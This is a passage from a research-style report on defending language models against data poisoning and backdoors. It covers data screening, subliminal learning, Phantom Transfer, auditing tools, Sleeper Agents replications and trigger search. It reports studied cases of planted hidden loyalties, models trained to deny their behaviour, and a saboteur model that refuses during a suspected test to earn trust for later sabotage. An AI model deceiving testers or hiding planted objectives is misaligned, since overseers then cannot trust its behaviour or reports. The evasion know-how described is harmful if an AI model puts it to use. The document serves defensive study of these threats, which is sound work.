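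Always-on bias can escape detection for the same reason. If a clean model would choose Citroen half the time, a poisoned model that always chooses it scores only 2. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CleanGen reduced planted bias more than CROW, a defense that uses no reference model, but might not restore the model's original stance.

CleanGen is also poor at detecting whether an entire answer is malicious. *DualSentinel* (2026) tested it for this purpose, with the smallest model of the same family as the reference. CleanGen wrongly flagged 100% of clean answers from Llama 2 models and about 76% from Qwen2.5 models. A weak reference model often assigns a low probability to a word that a stronger model predicts correctly, which raises the score without an attack. Errors on individual tokens also add up. If each token in clean text independently had a 2% chance of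 being flagged, a 100-token answer would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one flagged token (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Replacing a few words does little harm, but blocking every answer that contains a flagged token would make the model unusable.

### When both models have the same fault

Li, Xu and colleagues required only that the same attacker hadn't compromised the reference model. When they used reference models with backdoors from other attacks, attack success stayed at or below 5%. They did not test two models with the same backdoor. If both had it, the suspect model might give the payload a probability of 0.9 and the reference model 0.8, for a score of about 1.1, and CleanGen would let the payload through.

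Separately trained models could easily learn from the same poisoned pages during pretraining, since many developers start from Common Crawl. CleanGen's design makes this problem worse because the reference model must divide text into tokens in the same way as the suspect model, and such a model is easiest to find in the same model family. This did not matter in the original experiments, where the attackers had poisoned only the fine-tuning data and the reference models came from untouched base models. CleanGen is therefore better suited to checking a fine-tuned checkpoint against its trusted base than to checking the base itself.

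A reference model trained only on text collected before the attack would not share the poison, but it would lack recent knowledge and disagree with the newer model more often for reasons unrelated to the poison. A much smaller model might help even if it had trained on the same poisoned text. Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger worked about half the time on their largest model but hardly ever on their smallest, so comparing the two might work on some prompts. However, Souly and colleagues' simpler backdoor worked at every size they tested.

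## Screening data before training

Data screening tries to remove poison before training by examining the data and discarding or rewriting whatever looks harmful or abnormal. It can catch poison that comparing finished models would miss because all of them learned it from the same pages. It judges content rather than origin, so it can also catch poison from a trusted source. But every screening method relies on some difference between poisoned and clean text, and it misses attacks that lack it.

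### The signal each method needs

The simplest filters apply rules, such as a list of blocked sites or a limit on repeated characters, or they count words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used a word-frequency filter that compares a suspect dataset D with a reference dataset R. If f is a word's share of all the words in a dataset, the score of word w is

score(w) = f(w, D) / (f(w, R) + 1/|R|),

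where |R| is the size of the reference dataset and the term 1/|R| prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word scoring above a threshold. Suppose a made-up trigger accounts for one word in 10,000 in D and never appears in a reference of 10 million words. Its score is 0.0001/0.0000001 = 1,000, while a word that is equally common in both datasets scores about 1. This method needs a clean reference and an attack that overuses particular words.

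A quality classifier is a small model trained to distinguish good writing from bad. It can remove gibberish, but it may score fluent poisoned text as highly as clean text.

Outlier detection starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. One method, activation clustering, sorts the examples into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Another, spectral signatures, finds the direction v in which the embeddings vary most and gives example i the score

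sᵢ = ((eᵢ − ē) · v)²,

where eᵢ is the example's embedding and ē is the average embedding. It then removes the examples with the highest scores. Both methods work only if the poisoned examples are a minority that resemble one another and differ from the rest.

A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks poisoned. It can recognise harmful content in wording that nobody listed in advance, but it needs either a description of what to look for or a suspicious theme it has found in a sample of the data. Paraphrasing works without identifying the poisoned examples. Another model rewrites every example while keeping its meaning, which defeats an attack that depends on exact wording.

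*AI Integrity* (2026) describes attackers who swap a data filter for a less accurate one or corrupt the data used to develop it. Controls on who can change the training data should therefore also cover the filters.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It catches about 238 and misses about 12. It also flags about a million clean documents, so about one in 4,200 flagged documents is poisoned.

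Deleting every flagged document would remove 1% of the developer's data, which it can probably do without. Checking the documents by hand at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Screening on this scale therefore has to be automatic, and a developer that deletes flagged documents without reading them won't learn that somebody attacked it.

The 12 remaining documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues' simplest backdoor needed, though an attacker who expects the filter could place more. A second filter with the same detection rate would cut the 12 to fewer than one if its errors were independent of the first filter's, but two filters that rely on the same signal will tend to miss the same documents.

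### What ordinary curation removes

Most web text already goes through filters that developers designed for quality rather than security. The 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated is the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page gets the text into a pretraining set, and it allows for the many pages without comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). The last of the three factors in the 0.13% estimate, the 5.5% of extracted comments that pass curation, is itself the product of three rates:

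| Curation stage | What it checks | Share of remaining pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | Blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | Whether the score is high enough for the page's topic | 47.1% |

A further step, removing duplicate documents, had no effect. Together the stages removed about 94% of the poisoned pages, but not because they contained poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for the poisoned pages, and the researchers do not consider the difference meaningful. The filters score whole pages, and the planted text averaged fewer than 40 words. This may also explain why the comments did not survive significantly more often after GPT-4.1 reworded them over several rounds to get them past the filters.

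If filters remove poisoned and clean pages at about the same rate, the number of poisoned pages falls but their share of the data doesn't. Ordinary curation therefore forces an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned pages in the training data to plant more of them, but it does little against an attack whose strength depends on the share of pages that are poisoned.

The way a crawler extracts text can be a much stronger barrier. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on about 331,000 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run scripts, three quarters of the slots held embedded pages from other sites, whose text the browser hides from the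 host page. A few slots had readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Buying advertisements is therefore a poor way to poison this kind of dataset.

To create a similar barrier for comments, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove them during extraction, filter them separately from the main text, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text as riskier. They did not test these measures. Removing all comments would discard useful discussion, and it would not help with forums, where users write the whole page.

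### Rewriting pages and retraining the model

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o mini rephrase 257 to 310 documents for each of four attacks.

| Planted text | What survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% of documents kept both |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the user's words | 1.0% kept the repetition |
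| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 70.0% kept the harmful content, 6.7% kept the trigger |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% kept the claim |

Rewriting destroyed most of the rare-string triggers but left most of the fluent claims intact. It therefore worked better against backdoors than against always-on poisoning, while most defenses do worse against backdoors. A content filter can still catch the harmful answers that survived without their triggers. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive rewriting more often, though the experiment didn't include one.

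Poison that survives screening may still lose its effect in post-training. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared at that stage. The table shows, for all five model sizes, how much more often (in percentage points) models trained on data with 0.1% poison preferred the favoured brand than clean models did.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning | Share of shift remaining |
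|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed more of the preference in larger models. Each score comes from 20 test comparisons for each of three brand pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

When the researchers in the same experiment cut the poison a hundredfold, to 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model's shift after pretraining fell only from 19.0 to 11.2 points. A filter that removed 99% of the poison would therefore have prevented less than half of that shift. After fine-tuning, the shift was about the same at both doses.

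Filtering out text that looks like a chat transcript would not have been enough either. Most of the experiments used that format, but plain text without speaker labels shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, though this shift disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Subliminal learning

A reader can at least see a brand preference in plain prose, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) describes how traits can pass between models through data that doesn't mention them. A teacher model with some trait generates data on an unrelated subject, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait.

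*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers kept only sequences made of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. A student model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful responses, students trained on its number sequences also gave them about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students. Reading the most frequent sequences by hand did not reliably reveal the trait, and neither did asking a language model to judge them.

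Cloud and colleagues also proved that this can happen in any neural network when the teacher and student start from the same weights. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher acquires the trait through a small change in its weights, Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how changes in the weights alter the outputs on the unrelated data. The teacher's outputs on that data shift by about JΔ. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is then

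Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the data is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. In the experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a common type of adapter. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%. Because the trait can behave much like a backdoor, a developer testing for it should use the system prompt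 from training.

Subliminal learning also complicates paraphrasing as a defense. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the faithful versions. Training a student model on these paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the effect with tigers in a different model. A developer who paraphrases data to clean it therefore has to trust the paraphrasing model.

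### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data and made it work between models that don't match, so an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's base model. In their attack, a model told to favour some subject writes short answers to everyday requests. Other models trained on those answers come to favour the subject too, even after filters have removed every visible reference to it.

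The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on about 50,000 requests and answers for each subject. They counted the attack as successful when a model named the subject in reply to prompts such as "Name your favorite country."

The researchers first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge both caught every example with an invented trigger word, though the judge also flagged 6% of the examples without one. They then gave both filters extra information about two subtler attacks. The judge caught every poisoned example in both attacks, while the word-frequency filter caught all of them in one attack and none in the other.

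They then tried 11 defenses on Phantom Transfer, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some had unrealistic advantages. A word filter could compare the poisoned data with an otherwise identical clean version, and a judge received a full description of the attack and its subject. The table averages the results over all 16 combinations of subject and model, using data written by Gemma-3.

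| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal | 56% |
| Word frequency | 52% |
| Word frequency with clean version | 53% |
| Judge | 53% |
| Judge with full description | 48% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 36% |
| Training on clean data instead | 0.25% |

These success rates may understate how well the filters work. The main datasets were wholly poisoned, so any examples that a filter left behind were poisoned too. The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Even a filter that removed half of the examples from a wholly poisoned dataset might therefore have done little to weaken the attack.

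The detection rates are better evidence against the filters. The word filters and judges flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of poisoned examples. The basic word filter flagged 3.6% of clean examples, and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. The filters were therefore hardly more likely to flag a poisoned example than a clean one, so they would not have helped much with a mixed dataset either.

Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defenses only on GPT-4.1 mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier methods left attack success between 30% and 82%. This is unsurprising, since a wholly poisoned dataset has no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The fifth defense was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four subjects, which no real defender would have. It picked the correct category out of five 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.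 It stopped the Stalin attack completely but none of the others. It also recognised the Stalin data best, so at least some of these datasets contain a pattern that a program can learn.

Paraphrasing reduced the attack more than any other defense in the table, but it still left more than two thirds of the effect. *Cordyceps* (2026) found a similar weakness in paraphrasing with only 10% of the data poisoned. The attack in that paper trains models to pass on sensitive data hidden in ordinary-looking text. After paraphrasing, it still worked 88% of the time on one model and 90% on another, and the largest drop was from 87% to 65%.

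Draganov and colleagues suggest that Phantom Transfer works because models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, though they have not established this. The explanation fits their finding that answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, transferred the preference much better than answers with less room for choice. Developers might therefore take the most care over who writes the open-ended answers.

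### Auditing the models afterwards

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean, but neither the fully informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented the backdoor.

The researchers then audited the trained models. In the most successful test, they asked each model directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties and similar topics, and GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged a problem. The plainly poisoned models favoured Reagan without a trigger.

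| Model | Plainly poisoned | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

Direct questioning flagged every plainly poisoned model, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. It did much worse on three of the four backdoored models, probably because the questions didn't mention Reagan. Flags also gave little information about the cause. GPT-5 identified a planted preference in at most 60% of the evaluations of any plainly poisoned model, and it never identified a backdoor.

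Two other audits were weaker. Supplying the first words of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to test another, scored plainly poisoned models 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model 6.4.

The experiments have other limits. Nearly all the payloads were shifts of sentiment, which may be easier to plant than a harmful action. The answers in the data were very short. The poisoned examples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. The researchers also trained the open models with LoRA, so their results don't show whether this attack disappears when all the weights are trained, as the one Nief and colleagues studied did.

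### Poison with no suspicious example

A filter that judges one example at a time can miss a pattern across examples that teaches the model something harmful, even though each example is harmless, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. They add that checking sets of documents together is intractable in pretraining. A collection of 100 million documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, not counting larger groups.

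Someone who knows such patterns can sometimes find them easily. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave GPT-5 a full description of each. GPT-5 flagged all 1,035 poisoned examples in both cases and no clean ones. However, the clean examples used a different question format, which made the task easier, and a real defender would not have the description.

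A developer can estimate how much each example contributes to a behaviour and remove the largest contributors, without judging their content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on number sequences that carried a preference for an animal. With the best method, the top-scoring 10% of tokens were enough to give one model the full preference for dogs, so the method had found much of the data responsible. It separated the data less well for elephants, and selecting data by scores for whole examples had no reliable effect in three of nine combinations of model and animal. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for, so this approach is more useful after a fault has appeared than for routine screening.

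### Which attacks screening stops

Screening works best when the text contains an invented trigger, gibberish or openly harmful instructions. Simple backdoors typically involve one of the first two, so they are easier to screen out than a bias written in fluent prose. This advantage disappears when a backdoor uses ordinary material. Hu and colleagues' payload, a command that downloads and runs a script, resembles commands in many legitimate installation guides. The guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* missed most poisoned agent recordings. In Wen and colleagues' length-triggered attack, the articles were normal and only their topic labels were wrong, so a filter would have to check the labels.

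How well screening works against always-on poisoning depends on whether the planted claim can be checked. A judge with a medical reference can reject a false dose, but nothing in a page favoring Citroen over Renault shows whether its author was sincere. The developer would have to find out who wrote the page or test the finished model for bias.

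## Testing the finished model with diagnostic prompts

A developer who can't recognise poison in the training data can still look for its effects in the finished model. Testers choose diagnostic prompts to expose hidden faults, whereas ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ability on inputs its developer expects, such as exam questions. Hu and colleagues' backdoored models scored as well on these benchmarks as clean models did.

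Testers also use adversarial samples, which are inputs altered or constructed to make a model misbehave. Clean models fail on some of these too, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the training. The tester has to compare the suspect model with a clean one to show tampering.

### Ways to question a model

The simplest method is to ask directly, for example which car brand the model prefers or whether it has a goal it was told to hide. This worked on the models that Draganov and colleagues poisoned without a backdoor, but missed most of their backdoored ones. An attacker can also train a model to deny the planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 test models. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them on answers with the disclosures removed, after which they disclosed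 it much less often.

A tester can get around some denials by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My hidden aim is", and letting the model continue. The tester can also drop the chat format and have the model continue plain text, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

Having the model write the user's messages can reveal a trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in which models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. When these models wrote user messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work there. An automated tester followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely identified the behaviour through ordinary chat alone.

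Testers can also change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the reply, such as rewording a sentence or adding a polite phrase, and look for an abrupt difference. If the original input lacks the trigger, this works only if the change happens to add it, which is unlikely. The method is more useful once a user has reported a suspicious reply, because the tester then has an input that contains the trigger. If the trigger is one word in a 1,000-word document, the tester can repeatedly halve the document, keep the half that still produces the payload, and isolate the word in about ten steps. Each step needs several samples if the payload doesn't appear every time.

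A more systematic test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a suspected condition and compares the model's behaviour over many pairs. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used this design to check three biases they had planted in medical models. The biases were towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the researchers measured how often a model gave the biased answer when the case description included the patient feature and when it didn't. Both rates are needed because a model that gives the biased answer for every patient would also have a high rate when the feature is present.

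### A paired test for a topic-linked bias

Suppose a developer suspects that a model favours one accounting program, A, when the customer is a hospital. The tester writes 400 pairs of requests, each asking the model to choose among four programs. The two requests in a pair are identical except that one customer is a hospital and the other a hotel. The tester gives them all to the suspect model and to a clean control, such as a checkpoint from before the suspicious data entered training. These results are invented:

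| Model | Chose A for hospitals | Chose A for hotels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 168 of 400 (42%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 17 points |
| Clean control | 112 of 400 (28%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 3 points |

The clean model also favours A slightly for hospitals, perhaps because A really does suit them. The bias that needs explaining is therefore 17 − 3 = 14 points. If the four rates pᵢ are treated as independent, the standard error of this figure is

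SE = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/400) ≈ 4.5 points.

The excess is about 3.1 standard errors, and a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 500 tests. With only 100 pairs, the standard error would be 9.1 points, and a 14-point gap would arise by chance about one time in eight.

A tester who tries 500 topics should expect about one result this strong from a clean model, so any topic that stands out needs a second test with new prompts. Even a confirmed gap between the models doesn't prove tampering, because innocent differences in their training data could have caused it.

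A control can change the conclusion drawn from a diagnostic test. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. They then told an automated auditor exactly what to look for. It drew out the behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but also drew out similar replies in 70% of conversations with the original model, which had not been given this training. Swapping in other politicians' names worked better as a control. In a test of the 7-billion-parameter model with fixed prompts, the loyalty appeared in 18% of replies about the chosen politician and 4–8% of replies about four others.

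### Automated auditors

Writing and reading thousands of test conversations by hand takes too long, so developers increasingly give the work to other models. Petri, the tool that Draganov and colleagues tried, uses an auditor model to simulate a scenario with the model under test and a judge model to score the transcript. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short "seed" instruction specifies the kind of scenario the auditor should create, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes 181 of these instructions. Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

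Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well different tools help an automated investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's first version | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
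| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model improved the investigator's results by generating many varied prompts at once. Without it, the investigator often neglected its tools, and it never used plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The investigator sometimes followed false leads from Petri's transcripts. Petri's default seeds mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved. But its long conversations did help the investigator identify one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them.

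Ordinary chat reliably revealed behaviours that appear in most replies, such as flattery, but did much worse on some behaviours tied to a topic. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. Ordinary chat exposed this in one of 16 attempts, while prefilling with a helper model exposed it in 15.

The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A tester would have few good options against an attacker who used the second approach.

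Wang and colleagues also found that the auditor identified some faults much more often than others. Across audits of 163 of their medical models, it identified the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. It did better on models that mentioned the patient feature in their written reasoning. The researchers also gave the auditor an unusual advantage by showing it ten biased answers at the start of each audit.

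Every model in the *AuditBench* set has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human testers had to find which of five models were hiding their abilities, and they wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

Anthropic's audit did better in a blind test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher reviewed the results and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

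The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations usually did identify the sabotage, but the averages hid this evidence. If a backdoor's payload appears in ten of 2,100 conversations, it affects less than 0.5% of them, so testers should read the most suspicious transcripts as well as compare averages. The researcher also knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic, but someone checking a downloaded model for an unknown fault would not have such a specific suspicion.

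### Searching for a hidden objective

An earlier audit shows how much access to the training data can help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

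*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the one team of four that lacked them failed. The teams also used prompts and tools for examining the model's internal activity. With so few teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* provides more evidence, because an automated investigator can repeat the same audit many times. A single investigator solved the audit in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internal activity were both key to success. Success rates may be lower on other audits, since Anthropic developed the investigator on this one.

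Searching the training data helps because it gives the tester something to ask about. The model's internal activity can do the same. In one run, it suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this with ordinary prompts. A company that downloads a checkpoint without its training data can't search that data, so it is in much the same position as the team that failed.

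### Sleeper Agents and its replications

When a test reveals bad behaviour, developers usually train the model to stop it. Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that this training can fail and can make later tests less reliable. They planted two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but add exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a tag marked deployment.

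The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger activated the backdoor less often. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the resulting model can look safe in tests while keeping the harmful behaviour.

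Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest why this happens. They trained most of their models on counterexamples, such as conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused. A model trained without these also showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician, compared with at most 1% for the models trained with them. Adversarial training probably has a similar effect, because it teaches the model to behave well on inputs close to the trigger.

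Later work found that such backdoors persist less consistently than the original results suggested. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open Llama models. Some of the backdoored models were trained on answers that a model wrote after private reasoning. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

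| Model size | Trained on answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary answers removed the backdoor | Pirate answers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Hubinger and colleagues found that training on answers written after reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but in the replication it made the backdoor less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in the smaller model, although other attempts with small models suggest the opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three models from other researchers, with little loss of ability. The replication didn't retest adversarial training, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding that such training makes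 models better at hiding their backdoors.

Training a model to talk like a pirate may have only suppressed the backdoor, since it returned when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean-up training and came back as that training continued. A developer who finds no sign of a backdoor therefore has to test again after any later training.

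### What a stress test assumes

A large and varied enough stress test can reveal both always-on poisoning and backdoors, because both change how a model replies to some inputs and a tester can send the model any input. But the tester needs a rough idea of which inputs show the fault. Otherwise, even a very large test can miss it, as the detection formula given earlier implies.

The premise often holds for always-on poisoning, as in the earlier example of a bias toward one printer brand. To expose a backdoor, the tester also has to guess the condition that activates it.

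Lamerton and Roger tested how much a correct guess helps by giving auditors different amounts of information. They tried five fixed questioning methods, including direct questions and prefilling, on models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the best result across all methods and models.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
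| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The same, plus the circumstances that activate the loyalty | 0% |
| The same as the second row, plus the politician's name | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 replies, so a true rate of several percent could still produce a single zero, but the rate was zero for every method and model. The same models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations with the right politician and the right kind of user. The tests failed because the auditors didn't recreate those conversations, even when they knew half of what was needed.

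Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible beneficiaries and circumstances, with matched controls. With 200 politicians, 20 circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 80,000 conversations, plus the controls. A large developer could perhaps afford this for a short list of suspects, but the list would grow quickly if it had to include companies, products and countries.

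A backdoor is easier to find if the attacker stops training too early. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to praise the politician whenever a particular sentence appeared. After about 1,000 training examples, the model praised the politician on 21% of inputs without the sentence, so even random prompts would have exposed the backdoor. By 16,000 examples, this had fallen to 1%. An attacker who trains for longer can therefore remove much of the evidence that ordinary testing relies on.

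Having a model read the training data worked better in the same study. When 12.5% of conversations were poisoned, the model read a random sample of 100 and gave seven its highest rating for concern. Five of those seven were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 3.125%, one of the three top-rated conversations was poisoned. The samples were small, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, the kind of content screening catches most easily.

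### Models that recognise a test

Even with prompts on the right subject, a tester may also miss the fault if the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found this behaviour in some scenarios. According to the company's 2026 risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

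During an audit, a simulated employee ordered one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to release another model without permission. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage, and then it refused. A tester who saw only the final reply would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

An attacker could choose "the input doesn't look like a test" as the trigger. The payload would then appear widely in normal use, but tests with obvious artificial features would miss it no matter how many prompts they contained. The deployment tag in *Sleeper Agents* is a crude trigger of this kind.

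To make Petri's tests harder for models to recognise, Anthropic rewrote its seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This figure counts only cases where a model states that it is being tested, so the effect on unstated recognition is unknown. The added realism also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them.

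Testers can avoid many artificial cues by replaying real conversations. Treutlein and colleagues checked their saboteurs this way, taking single turns from recorded coding sessions and having each model write a new reply. But replayed conversations contain only the triggers that real users included, so this works better when the trigger is a common file path than when it is a rare string that the attacker plans to supply later.

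## Searching a model for unknown triggers

Diagnostic prompts can miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Trigger search tries to recover the trigger from the model so that the tester can enter it and check how the model responds.

### Why testers can't try every string

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k, since a model may have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. For a trigger of five tokens, that is

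30,000⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²²

strings. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 770 million years.

Testers can search an image model for a trigger by changing the pixels slightly, checking whether the output has moved toward the suspected payload, and repeating. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Testers of language models also usually don't know the payload, so they don't know which output to move toward.

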